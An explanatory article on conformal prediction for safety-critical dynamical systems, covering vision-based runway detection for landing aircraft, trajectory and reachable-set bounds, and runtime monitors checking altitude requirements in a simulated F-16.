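# Conformal prediction for safety-critical dynamical systems and aircraft landing guidance

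## What does a conformal bound promise?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts an error bound around the output of any predictor, including a neural network. The user picks a probability, say 95%, and the method uses the predictor's past errors to construct an interval that contains the true value with at least that probability. If the output is a category, the method gives a set of candidate answers instead. Engineers have applied it to robots, forecasts of how a vehicle will move, and cameras that help an aircraft find the runway.

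In the runway case, a camera on a landing aircraft films the ground ahead, and a neural network estimates where the runway is in each image. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* describes one such system, which the company Daedalean and the US Federal Aviation Administration tested in flight as an aid to pilots of small aircraft and a backup to GPS. The system found runways from its training data and runways not in that data. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into three stages: detect the runway in the image, locate a few key points on it, and use those points to calculate the aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the runway.

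The network's estimate will always be somewhat wrong. If it places the runway 1.3° to the left of the nose, someone has to say whether the true angle could be 1.5° or 5°, and how often that statement will be false.

### How an approach works today

Most airliners follow radio signals down to the runway. The instrument landing system (ILS) has two ground transmitters, the localizer for left-right guidance and the glide slope for vertical guidance. The glide slope beam is 1.4° tall, according to CFI Notebook's *Instrument Landing System*. The alternative is satellite navigation, with corrections from additional satellites or a ground station. The final segment of a precision approach starts about 7 nautical miles from the runway threshold, according to *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* by Thys, Macabiau and colleagues. This segment ends at the decision altitude,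 and a precision approach typically lasts about 150 seconds.

At that point, a pilot who cannot finish the landing by eye must break it off and climb away, which is called a missed approach. The height of that point depends on the equipment. A US Navy training text, *Glide Slope Transmitter*, gives a minimum decision height of 200 feet for a Category I ILS and 100 feet for Category II. Category III has no minimum.

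Cameras are attractive because radio aids are becoming less dependable. Thys and colleagues report that conventional ground stations are being reduced to a minimum network, and that radio interference near airports can cut off satellite signals mid-approach, forcing a missed approach. A camera transmits nothing and isn't affected by radio jamming. Many airliners already carry cameras to help the crew see, but these rarely earn "operational credit", so the crew usually can't count them towards the navigation performance the approach requires.

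*Conformal Prediction for Regression Models with Asymmetrically Distributed Errors* (Vilfroy, Bombrun and colleagues, 2024) calls runway localization during landing "semi-autonomous aircraft navigation". The term is loose, because in the pilot-support systems described above, the software estimates where the runway is, and the crew still compares that estimate with the view outside and decides whether to land. Thys and colleagues use a risk budget in which the crew is assumed to reduce the danger from a loss of guidance by a factor of 2,000, since they can often continue visually in the last seconds. For wrong guidance that triggers no alert, the factor is only seven. A camera system that stops giving estimates is therefore much less of a worry than one that gives wrong estimates without an alert, and this is the main reason to want a trustworthy error bound next to each estimate.

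### From past errors to a bound

The usual version of the method is split conformal prediction, so named because it splits the labelled data into a part for training and a part for measuring errors. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out for any predictor. For the runway angle it goes like this:

1. Train the network on one set of labelled images, then freeze it.
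2. Take n further labelled cases that played no part in the training. This is the calibration set. For each case compute a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly the prediction fits the true outcome. Here the score is the size of the error, |true angle − predicted angle|.
3. Choose the miss level α, the largest acceptable probability that the true value falls outside the bound. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one of rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". Call this score q.
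4. For each new image, report the predicted angle plus or minus q.

The calibration cases have to be new to the network because a network usually does better on images it has trained on. Errors from the training images would give a bound that is too small.

The guarantee assumes only that the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite pool, such as 20 approaches picked at random from an archive of 500, with the last pick treated as the new case. Exchangeable cases don't have to be independent. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, two binary variables take the values (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. The first value is a good predictor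 of the second, but swapping the two variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

Because the network is frozen, one fixed formula produces every score, so the n+1 scores (n from calibration, one from the new case) are also exchangeable. The rest of the proof uses their ranks. Suppose for now that no two scores are equal.

- Line up all n+1 scores by size. The new score is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on up to the largest, so each place has probability 1/(n+1).
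- It is therefore among the k smallest with probability k/(n+1).
- Being among the k smallest of all n+1 scores is the same event as being no larger than q. If the new score is below q, at most k−1 calibration scores are smaller than it. If it is above q, at least k are.
- So the bound holds with probability k/(n+1). Because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up, this is at least 1−α.

Ties between scores can raise the coverage probability but never lower it. Without ties, only the rounding can raise coverage above 1−α, and it does so by less than 1/(n+1).

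This argument doesn't depend on how the network works, how good it is, or what shape its errors have. The errors could follow a bell curve, or they could be tiny on most days and occasionally very large. This is what statisticians mean by "distribution-free", and Nguyen, Barber and colleagues, in *Preface to 'Advancing uncertainty quantification in Artificial Intelligence systems using Conformal Prediction'*, consider it the method's most valuable feature. A bad network gets a wide bound. If a network guessed at random, its calibration errors and its bound would both be many degrees, but the bound would still hold 95% of the time. Valid coverage is therefore no evidence that the predictor is good, which has to be judged from the width of the bound.

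The n+1 in the formula matters when the calibration set is small. Suppose there are 20 calibration errors and the target is 95%. The 19th smallest error is at least as large as 19 of the 20 past errors, or 95%, but the chance that the next error stays within it is only 19/21, or 90.5%. The conformal rule uses the largest error instead, because ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20, and this raises the chance to 20/21, or 95.2%.

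### An example with 19 approaches

Suppose the network has estimated the sideways angle to the runway on 19 calibration approaches, one image from each. The (invented) errors, in degrees and already sorted, are:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19, 0.21, 0.24, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.44, 0.62

With α = 0.05, the rank is ⌈20 × 0.95⌉ = 19, so the bound is the largest of the 19 errors, 0.62°. On the next approach, the network estimates that the runway is 1.30° left of the nose, and the system reports an interval from 0.68° to 1.92°. The new error can fall in any of 20 positions relative to the 19 old ones, and the interval misses only when the new error is above them all, which is 1 position in 20, or exactly the 5% that the user allowed.

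The 0.62° bound can be valid without being tight enough to be useful. It corresponds to about 140 metres to either side at 7 nautical miles, and about 20 metres at one nautical mile. If a user accepts α = 0.10, the rank is 18 and the bound narrows to 0.44°.

The bound in this example is also based on little evidence. At α = 0.05, it equals the error on the worst approach in the set. If that error had been 2° instead of 0.62°, the bound would be 2°, whatever the other 18 errors were.

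Nineteen is also the smallest number that works at this level. With 18 errors the rule asks for rank ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈18.05⌉ = 19, and there is no 19th error. By convention the bound is then infinite: the interval includes every possible angle, which is true and useless. In general a finite bound needs k ≤ n. Since n is a whole number, rounding up makes no difference to that condition, and it becomes

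(n+1)(1−α) ≤ n, which rearranges to 1 ≤ α(n+1), or n ≥ 1/α − 1.

So α = 0.05 needs at least 19 calibration cases, α = 0.01 needs 99, and α = 0.001 needs 999. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey for control engineers, gives the same limit as (1−δ)/δ, where δ is the miss level. These counts are only the minimum for a finite bound. With that few cases, the bound is always the largest calibration error.

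### What the 95% averages over

The theorem's probability covers the draw of the calibration cases and the draw of the new case together, as Lindemann and colleagues stress. This is weaker than a guarantee that this system is within 0.62° on 95% of landings. To test the theorem, one would have to repeat the whole procedure many times with the same network, each time drawing 19 new calibration approaches, computing a bound, and checking whether it holds on one further approach. The bound would change from one repetition to the next, and it would hold in at least 95% of them in the long run.

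Lindemann and colleagues ran this kind of test on a simulated robot that has to reach two places it can locate only through noisy sensors. The score was the larger of the two sensor errors, and the target was 95%. Over 500 repetitions, the bound held in 96.3% of cases with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. With 500 repetitions, chance alone moves such a figure by about one percentage point, so all three are consistent with the theorem. The calibration and test samples came from the same simulator, so exchangeability held by construction, and the test doesn't show whether a real flight would resemble its calibration data.

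An aircraft operator would calibrate once and then fly with the result. For that one calibration set, the long-run share of approaches within 0.62° could be above or below 95%. The theorem guarantees only a minimum for the average of that share over all possible calibration sets.

The guarantee also applies to only one new approach at a time. The bound of 0.62° holds on both of the next two approaches only if the largest of all 21 errors is one of the 19 calibration errors, which has a probability of 19/21, or 90.5%. The probability that the bound holds on all of the next 19 approaches is 19/38, so there is an even chance that at least one error will exceed it.

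Averaging over new cases gives the guarantee its name, marginal coverage. Write X for the image, Y for the true angle and C(X) for the reported interval. Then the two notions of coverage are:

- **Marginal coverage:** P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1−α, on average over calibration sets and over all the cases met in use.
- **Conditional coverage:** P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1−α for every possible input x. A more modest version asks for this within each of a few groups, such as all approaches to one airport or all approaches in fog.

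Conditional coverage implies marginal coverage, but not the other way round. If one approach in ten took place in fog, a bound that always held in clear air and never in fog would have 90% marginal coverage. Split conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that conditional coverage is impossible to guarantee in full generality.

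### The network's own confidence, and where the method came from

Many neural networks already output a confidence score. A classifier typically ends in a softmax layer, which scales its outputs to be positive and add up to one, and people often read them as probabilities. A detector might give "runway" a score of 0.97, but nothing ensures that 97% of detections with that score are correct, because the score comes from the same training as the prediction and can be overfitted in the same way.

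Conformal prediction can still use this figure. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method that takes about 500 fresh labelled images, scores each as one minus the confidence the network gave to the correct class, and uses the score of the usual rank as a threshold. For a new image, it keeps every class whose score is no higher than the threshold. The resulting set contains the correct class with the chosen probability, however poorly the network's confidence matches its accuracy.

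The same works for angles. If the network also outputs an estimate σ of its likely error, the score can be the actual error divided by σ, and the interval becomes the prediction plus or minus q times σ. The interval is then wider where the estimated error is larger, for instance far from the runway, whereas the plain version has the same width everywhere. The marginal guarantee still holds if σ is poor, but the narrow and wide intervals will be in the wrong places. Angelopoulos and colleagues regard the choice of score as the most important decision in applying the method.

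Conformal prediction grew out of work on random sequences that Vladimir Vovk began as a student of Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow. Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vapnik and Craig Saunders developed its first forms between 1996 and 1999, and Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in 2003. In 1941, Samuel Wilks had already published related work on tolerance regions, which use past observations to bound future ones. The original conformal method retrained the predictor for every candidate answer, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as computationally infeasible for deep neural networks. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002, which trains the predictor only once.

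## How can a bound cover a whole trajectory?

The 0.62° bound from the 19-approach example covers one image on one new approach. If the network gives an estimate every second during a final segment of 150 seconds, an error has 150 chances to exceed the bound, and the crew would want to know how often at least one will. The same problem arises in forecasting. If a model predicts an aircraft's altitude at each of the next 25 time steps, we need to know how wide the band around the prediction must be to contain the whole path with 95% probability. Such a path is a trajectory, the sequence of states (such as position and speed) that a system passes through over time.

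### One flight is one calibration case

Counting every time step as a separate calibration case breaks exchangeability, because haze or a slightly misaligned camera affects consecutive images. Suppose 19 approaches supply 2,850 errors. In the extreme case where the error stays constant during each approach, there are only 19 different values, each repeated 150 times. A miss level of 0.1% needs 999 cases, so 2,850 seems enough, and the conformal rule sets the bound at the 2,849th smallest error, which is the error on the worst approach. The next approach has a 1 in 20 chance of being worse, so the true miss probability is 5%, fifty times the requested level.

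A second problem with forecasts is that errors usually grow the further ahead the model predicts. An error one step ahead and an error 25 steps ahead have different distributions, so swapping them changes the joint probability.

The usual remedy is to treat each whole trajectory as one calibration case, so a flight counts once regardless of its length. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* that trajectories drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable, even if the steps within each depend strongly on one another. Other methods, such as adaptive conformal inference, work along a single time series, but their guarantees hold only in the long run, which Cleaveland and colleagues consider insufficient for safety-critical uses.

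### A separate bound for each step

Write e_t for the distance between the true and the predicted state at step t, and T for the number of steps. The simplest construction runs split conformal prediction T times on the same n flights, once for each step, at miss level α/T instead of α. If q_t is the bound for step t, then

P(e_t > q_t for at least one t) ≤ P(e_1 > q_1) + … + P(e_T > q_T) ≤ T × α/T = α.

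The first inequality is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. It holds for any kind of dependence between the steps.

This construction needs a lot of data because the minimum number of calibration cases rises from 1/α − 1 to T/α − 1. With T = 100 and α = 0.05, each step needs a bound that holds with 99.95% probability, which requires at least 1,999 calibration flights.

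The band also tends to be wider than necessary, because in practice errors cluster. A flight that leaves the band at one step usually leaves it at neighbouring steps too, so a few flights account for most of the misses, and the share of flights with any miss is well below 5%. If the errors at the 100 steps were independent, that share would be 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ = 4.88%, very close to the 5% that the union bound allows.

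### One score for the whole flight

Cleaveland and colleagues avoid the union bound by giving each flight a single nonconformity score, its largest weighted error:

R = max(w₁e₁, w₂e₂, …, w_T e_T).

Split conformal prediction on the n scores gives a number C such that R ≤ C with probability at least 1−α. The largest weighted error is no larger than C exactly when all of them are, so with the same probability

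e_t ≤ C/w_t for every t from 1 to T.

The minimum number of calibration flights no longer depends on the number of steps. At α = 0.05 it is 19, whether each flight has 100 steps or 5,000.

The weights determine the shape of the band. Suppose typical errors are 1 m, 3 m and 10 m at three successive steps. With equal weights, the third error nearly always determines the score, and if C is 22 m, the band extends 22 m to each side at every step. With weights 1, 1/3 and 1/10, C might be 2.4 m, and the band would extend 2.4 m, 7.2 m and 24 m to each side. It would be slightly wider than the equal-weight band at the last step but much narrower at the first.

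The weights have to come from flights outside the calibration set, since otherwise the calibration scores and the new score would not be exchangeable. Cleaveland and colleagues use a separate batch of flights to find the weights, summing to one, that minimize the 1−α quantile of R. They turn this into an optimization problem that standard software solves in a fraction of a second. Choosing the weights therefore requires flights beyond the 19 that calibration needs at minimum.

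Their main test used a simulated F-16 fighter manoeuvring to avoid the ground. A neural network used the altitude over the past 2.5 seconds to predict it at 25 steps over the next 2.5 seconds. Of 1,900 trajectories not used in training, 1,000 were used for weights and calibration and 900 for testing, and the team repeated the random split 100 times. With a target of 95%, the single-score band contained the whole altitude path in 95.3% of test flights on average, and the union-bound band in 99.3%.

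These figures show roughly how strongly the errors cluster. The union bound allows a miss rate of 0.2% at each step, or an average of 0.05 missed steps per 25-step flight. Since only 0.7% of flights had any miss, those that left the band must have done so at about six or seven steps on average.

Cleaveland and colleagues also varied how many of the 1,000 flights they used to set the weights. Using 400 instead of 100 made the band slightly narrower but left fewer flights for calibration, and the standard deviation of coverage across splits rose from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

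A second test, on simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, gave average coverage of 95.6% for the single score and 99.5% for the union bound. The single score reduced the width by a larger proportion here than for the F-16. Cleaveland and colleagues suspect this is because the pedestrian errors have longer tails, so very large errors are more common.

Suppose the errors at each of 100 steps follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, α is 0.05 and calibration data are plentiful. The union bound then gives a band that extends about 3.48σ to each side. The single-score band extends about 3.47σ if the errors are independent across steps, but only 1.96σ if they all rise and fall together. The union-bound band can therefore be up to about 1.8 times as wide. If the errors follow a double exponential distribution, which has longer tails, it can be up to about 2.5 times as wide.

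### From a predicted path to a reachable set

A band of this kind surrounds one predicted path from a known starting point. Before a flight, an engineer may instead want to know where the aircraft could be at each later time if it starts anywhere in a given set of states. The states it could be in at a given time form the reachable set, and the sequence of reachable sets over time is called a flowpipe. If the flowpipe never touches an unsafe state, such as an altitude below the terrain, the system is safe over that period.

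Traditional tools compute flowpipes from the equations of motion. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, address systems whose equations are unavailable or too complicated but for which a simulator exists. Their method has four steps:

1. Simulate many trajectories from random starting states, and train a neural network to predict the whole trajectory from the starting state. This network is the surrogate model, a simplified stand-in for the simulator.
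2. Compute a set S that contains every trajectory the surrogate can output from the allowed starting states. The network is made of linear pieces, so existing software can pass a whole set through it instead of one point at a time.
3. Simulate new calibration trajectories, score each by its largest weighted error over all time steps and state variables, and compute C from the scores as before.
4. Enlarge S by C/w_j in both directions along each coordinate j. A coordinate here is one state variable at one time step.

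The surrogate's own trajectory is always in S. With probability at least 1−α, the true trajectory differs from it by at most C/w_j in every coordinate and so lies in the enlarged set. An inaccurate surrogate makes the flowpipe wide but doesn't invalidate it.

Hashemi and colleagues tried this on a simulated quadcopter that a neural network keeps hovering. The state has 12 variables (position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates) and each 5-second flight has 100 steps, so a trajectory consists of 1,200 numbers. The target coverage was 99.99%. By the rule above, a union bound over 1,200 numbers would need about 12 million calibration trajectories. They give a figure of 24 million for an earlier union-bound method, whose formula requires about twice as many. The single score needs 9,999, and they used 20,000, so C is the second-largest score.

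On 300,000 new simulated flights, the error bound held in 99.99% of cases. The flowpipe contained all 10,000 flights checked against it. The flowpipe result is weak evidence for such a high target, because 10,000 flights would include no misses 37% of the time even if the true miss probability were exactly 0.01%. A test on a simpler system, with two variables and a 95% target, is more informative. There the error bound held in 95.05% of cases, and the flowpipe contained the trajectory in 96.31%. The flowpipe does better because a trajectory that strays too far from its own prediction can still be close to the prediction for some other starting state.

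The quadcopter analysis took 62,000 simulated flights, more than a flight-test programme could produce. It used 40,000 for training, 2,000 for adjusting the weights and 20,000 for calibration.

### Tighter boxes and longer horizons

The error region in the 2024 method is a box centred on zero, with sides parallel to the state axes. That wastes space if the surrogate's errors lean one way, or if errors in two variables tend to occur together. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, shift and rotate the box. They use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. From the errors on the training data they compute the mean error ē and a matrix V whose columns are these directions. They then express each new error e in the new coordinates, r = Vᵀ(e − ē), and score the trajectory by

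R = max over j of |r_j|/ω_j,

where ω_j is the largest |r_j| in the training data. Calibration on new trajectories proceeds as before.

They also replaced the single large network with many small ones, each of which predicts the state at one time step directly from the starting state. No network takes another's output as input, so errors don't accumulate along the trajectory. For the quadcopter, the networks were small enough for the software to compute their output sets exactly. The 2024 study had used a faster approximation that makes the sets larger than necessary.

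The first of three experiments repeated the hovering quadcopter test with 42,000 training and 20,000 calibration trajectories, again at the 99.99% level. In the published plots, the new flowpipe is narrower than the old one. The plots don't show how much of the reduction comes from the rotated box and how much from the exact computation.

In the second experiment, a quadcopter flew to a series of goals for 5 seconds at 1,000 steps per second, and the flowpipe spanned 4,501 of those steps. The third used a 27-variable model of a vehicle powertrain over 4,000 steps, with a 95% target and an allowance for distribution shift. Hashemi and colleagues report no coverage rate on new test trajectories for any of the three experiments, so the theorem is the evidence that these flowpipes are valid. The experiments mainly show that the method can handle long horizons.

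A union bound would require too many calibration trajectories to cover such horizons. The table gives the minimum number needed for a finite bound under the rule above. "Values" means the number of errors the bound must cover at once.

| Case | Values | Miss level | Union bound | Single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 altitude | 25 | 5% | 499 | 19 |
| Worked example | 100 | 5% | 1,999 | 19 |
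| Hovering quadcopter | 1,200 | 0.01% | about 12 million | 9,999 |
| Quadcopter at 1,000 steps per second | 54,012 | 0.01% | about 540 million | 9,999 |

### Estimating the set from sampled states

Another approach needs no predictor at all. It takes a cloud of states that the system reached at one moment and fits a boundary around them, using a polynomial that is small where the samples are dense and large elsewhere. For a state x, let v(x) be the list of all products of its variables up to degree d, such as 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² for two variables and d = 2. Let M be the average of v(x)v(x)ᵀ over the samples. The polynomial is

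κ(x) = v(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ v(x),

which mathematicians call the inverse Christoffel function. With one variable and d = 1, it equals 1 + (x − mean)²/variance, so it simply measures the distance from the mean. Higher degrees can follow curved boundaries and separate clusters. The estimated reachable set consists of all x with κ(x) ≤ τ, for some threshold τ.

*Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (2021) introduced this use of the polynomial, without conformal prediction. It set τ to the largest κ among the samples used to fit the polynomial. Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi, in *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction* (2023), believe that the original guarantee overlooks the dependence this creates, and they restate its theorem as a conjecture. They instead fit the polynomial on one part of the data and set τ to the largest κ among n separate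 calibration samples.

This guarantee applies to the particular calibration set used, unlike the averages in the earlier constructions. With confidence 1−β, the estimated set misses at most a share α = 1 − β^(1/n) of future states. It can miss more only if all n calibration samples fall below the threshold that would miss exactly a share α. This happens with probability (1−α)ⁿ, and setting that equal to β gives the formula.

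For α = 0.05 and 99% confidence, 90 calibration samples are enough, in addition to those for the polynomial. The 2021 formula is

n ≥ (5/α) × [ln(4/β) + B × ln(40/α)],

where B is the number of products of the variables up to degree 2d. For two variables and degree 10, B is 231 and the formula asks for about 155,000 samples.

Tebjou and colleagues tested the method on an invented two-variable system whose true reachable set is four separate squares. With 200 calibration samples and 99% confidence, the estimated set should miss at most about 2% of future states. It missed more than that in six of 1,000 repetitions, fewer than the ten that 99% confidence allows.

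The estimate also wrongly included some of the area outside the squares. With 8,000 samples for the polynomial and 2,000 for calibration, it included 49.5% of that area at degree 6, 11.7% at degree 15 and 7.2% at degree 18. The coverage guarantee was the same in all three cases, but the degree 6 set would cause many more false alarms about unsafe states than the degree 18 set.

This guarantee covers a single time step. To cover 100 steps, one could build 100 sets and combine them with a union bound, or treat the whole trajectory as one long state. The second option quickly becomes impractical because M has one row for every product in v(x). The quadcopter's 12 variables at degree 6 give 18,564 rows even for a single time step.

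### Repeated forecasts and learned controllers

A flowpipe computed before take-off can't use anything observed in flight. In *Multi-step reachability with asymmetric conformal prediction for safety-critical autonomous systems* (2025), a thesis at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Chaabra starts a new forecast from the current state at each step and runs the surrogate forward over a limited horizon. Errors collected at each horizon determine how fast the bound grows. The upper and lower sides get separate bounds, so the margin widens only on the side where errors are large. This should give controllers earlier warnings and tighter limits.

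Restarting complicates the guarantee, however. A 150-second approach contains 30 consecutive 5-second forecasts, so if each has a 5% miss level, the chance of at least one miss could be far above 5%. Keeping that overall chance to 5% with a union bound would require at least 599 calibration flights. The calibration data must also include the kinds of states in which forecasts start during flight, since errors from the start of a flight may differ from those in the middle.

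*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a simpler surrogate, a least-squares model. It bounds the model's error when the model runs forward without corrections from new measurements, and it tracks the reachable set with zonotopes, which are symmetric, flat-sided shapes that are easy to transform. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct." Like the guarantee Tebjou and colleagues give, a PAC guarantee holds with a chosen confidence for the particular calibration set used.

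In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to neural network controllers. They train a controller together with a model that predicts one step ahead, and run the model repeatedly to predict over any horizon. For a given starting state, conformal bounds around the predicted path give a set of possible states at each step, and software checks whether any set includes an unsafe state.

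Ma and colleagues ran experiments on seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, lane following and drone flight. They used 1,000 calibration trajectories, a 10% miss level and 2,000 further starting states for the safety check. In the pole-balancing task, their controller kept a high verified probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while none of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20. But with these settings, their formula can't give a safety probability above 82.9%, even if all 2,000 starting states pass.

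Their safety theorem also requires the trajectory bound to hold with probability 1−α for every fixed starting state. This is conditional coverage, but conformal calibration gives only marginal coverage. The difference may not matter much in practice. If a share p of starting states passes the check, the theorem's reasoning gives a safety probability of p(1−α), before a discount for sampling error. Marginal coverage alone still supports p − α, on average over calibration sets. With α = 0.1, the two figures are 87.3% and 87% at p = 0.97, but 45% and 40% at p = 0.5.

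Ma and colleagues also compared the union bound with the single score. The two gave nearly the same result in most tasks, and the union bound did better in one drone task. They attribute these results to error bounds that hardly change over time, which makes the best weights nearly equal. That can't be the full explanation, because the union bound works at level α/T even with equal weights. The two methods give similar widths when errors have short tails or when the steps are only weakly dependent, so the advantage that Cleaveland and colleagues found won't appear in every system.

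### Between time steps and across starting states

All these bounds apply only at the sampled moments. A trajectory could leave the flowpipe after one step and return before the next, and the calibration scores would miss it. At an approach speed of 70 metres per second, an aircraft covers 3.5 metres in 0.05 seconds, the time step used in the hovering experiment. If a state variable can't change faster than L per second, enlarging each set by L times half a time step extends the bound to the moments between samples. For the aircraft's position, that adds 1.75 metres at this time step, or 3.5 centimetres at 1,000 steps per second. The value of L has to come from physics or engineering limits, because the sampled data can't establish it.

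A traditional flowpipe, computed from correct equations with bounded disturbances, contains the trajectories from every allowed starting state, whereas a conformal flowpipe contains most trajectories, averaged over the starting states in the calibration data. The trajectories that leave it may all start in one part of the starting set. Hashemi and colleagues drew their quadcopter's starting states uniformly, so their 99.99% coverage is an average over that uniform distribution and could be lower for an operator whose flights mostly begin near the edge of the set.

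The guarantee also does not limit how far a flight can stray outside the flowpipe. A flight that leaves it by a hundred metres counts as one miss, the same as one that leaves it by a centimetre.

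## Can such bounds warn of danger before it happens?

A flowpipe describes where an aircraft could go, but a pilot needs an alert when the current flight is likely to become unsafe, early enough to act on it. A runtime monitor is software that checks a system during operation and raises such alerts.

Checks before take-off can't warn that a particular flight is heading for danger. Even if they show that 99% of flights stay safe, today's flight may be among the other 1%, and its first few seconds may already contain signs of that. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues recommend combining these checks with checks during flight.

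### From a requirement to a margin

A monitor needs an exact definition of danger. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing one. Its simplest statements are inequalities about a single moment, such as "altitude is at least 750 metres". Longer statements are built from these using "and" and "not", along with "always", "eventually" and "until", which take time limits. One requirement could be "always, for the next two seconds, altitude is at least 750 metres".

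STL also gives each trajectory a robustness value, which is the margin by which the trajectory meets the requirement. A positive value means that it meets the requirement and a negative one that it doesn't. The rules are short:

- At one moment, the margin is the altitude minus 750.
- For "always", take the smallest margin in the period. For "eventually", take the largest.
- For "A and B", take the smaller of the two margins. For "not A", flip the sign.

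If an aircraft must always stay at or above 750 metres and it passes through 900, 790 and 800 metres, its margins are 150, 40 and 50 metres. The robustness is the smallest margin, 40 metres. Conformal prediction can bound the error in predicting this single number for the whole stretch of flight.

### The F-16 and the 750-metre floor

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, tried this on a simulated F-16 during an automatic ground-avoidance manoeuvre. Each run starts from a random airspeed, altitude, orientation and rotation rates. At 2.3 seconds, a neural network uses the altitudes so far to predict the altitude over the next 200 steps, or two seconds. The aircraft must stay at or above 750 metres throughout. The team used 1,520 flights for training, 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing, with a miss level of 5%.

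The direct method's nonconformity score is the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness. The score is positive when the prediction was too optimistic, which is the only kind of error that matters here. The calibration score of rank 5,397 becomes the bound C. The monitor clears a new flight if the flight's predicted robustness is larger than C.

The indirect method first bounds the altitude error at each of the 200 steps, using the union bound from the previous section. It then assumes the lowest altitude within the bound at every step and calculates the robustness of that worst case. The monitor clears the flight if this robustness is positive.

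The direct and indirect methods can give different results. Suppose the network predicts altitudes of 900, 790 and 800 metres at three steps, so the predicted robustness is 40 metres. If C is 25 metres, the flight is cleared under the direct method. If the separate bounds are 5, 20 and 60 metres, the worst-case altitudes are 895, 770 and 740 metres. The robustness under the indirect method is then −10 metres, so the flight is not cleared.

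On 96 of the 100 test flights, the prediction was too optimistic by at most C. This rate typically varies by about two percentage points by chance, so it fits the 95% target. No flight that either method cleared went below 750 metres, although this would also be true of a monitor that cleared no flights.

The union bound means the indirect method needs far more calibration data. Each step gets a miss level of 0.05/200, or 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration flights, while the direct method requires 19. Even with 5,680 flights, the rule sets the bound at each step to the largest error in the calibration set. The indirect method was visibly more cautious as a result. Lindemann and colleagues also tested two lane-keeping controllers in a driving simulator, but with 200 calibration runs for each, they had only enough data for the direct method. Using the single weighted score from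 the previous section would reduce the indirect method's minimum to 19.

The indirect method needs more data, but it shows when the margin might disappear, which could help in planning how to avoid this. Its altitude bounds also work for any number of requirements at once, whereas the direct method needs a new C for each. Neither method requires retraining the network when the requirement changes.

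### What a clearance promises

Lindemann and colleagues state that if the predicted robustness exceeds C, the flight meets the requirement with probability at least 95%. Their proof shows that the prediction is too optimistic by more than C on at most 5% of all flights, so at most 5% of all flights are both cleared and unsafe. The share of cleared flights that are unsafe can be higher than 5%. If the monitor clears only one flight in ten, half of the cleared flights could be unsafe without contradicting the proof.

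A worse problem for a warning system is that it can satisfy the theorem while missing every dangerous flight, because such flights are usually rare. Suppose 20 flights in 1,000 descend below the floor. The theorem allows 50 wrong clearances per 1,000 flights, so the monitor could clear all 20 dangerous flights.

### Calibrating on the dangerous cases

The remedy is to calibrate only on cases that turned out to be dangerous. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, developed such a guarantee for robots and driver alerts. Applied to the F-16, the idea would work like this:

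1. Collect m flights that did go below 750 metres, and record the robustness that the network predicted for each.
2. Choose a miss level ε, sort the m predicted values from lowest to highest, and take the one of rank ⌈(m+1)(1−ε)⌉ as the alert threshold.
3. On a new flight, raise an alert if the predicted robustness is at or below the threshold.

If the new flight is dangerous and exchangeable with the m earlier ones, the usual ranking argument gives

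P(alert | danger) ≥ 1−ε.

This is conditional coverage for one group, the dangerous cases. Luo and colleagues add a random tie-break, but the reasoning is the same.

With 19 dangerous flights and a miss level of 5%, the threshold is the highest of the 19 predicted margins. If the network wrongly predicted that one of those flights would clear the floor by 60 metres, and that was the highest prediction, the monitor has to raise an alert whenever the predicted margin is 60 metres or less, including on many flights that would have been safe.

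The minimum is again 1/ε − 1 cases, but now all of them must be dangerous. In practice, Luo and colleagues find that about 1.5/ε − 1 is enough for good results, or 29 cases at 5%. They compare this with the roughly 600 dangerous cases that a standard statistical-learning argument would need to establish a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence, but this comparison overstates the saving. By the formula Tebjou and colleagues use for reachable sets, 59 dangerous cases are enough for 95% confidence that this particular monitor misses at most 5%, if the threshold is the highest of the 59 values.

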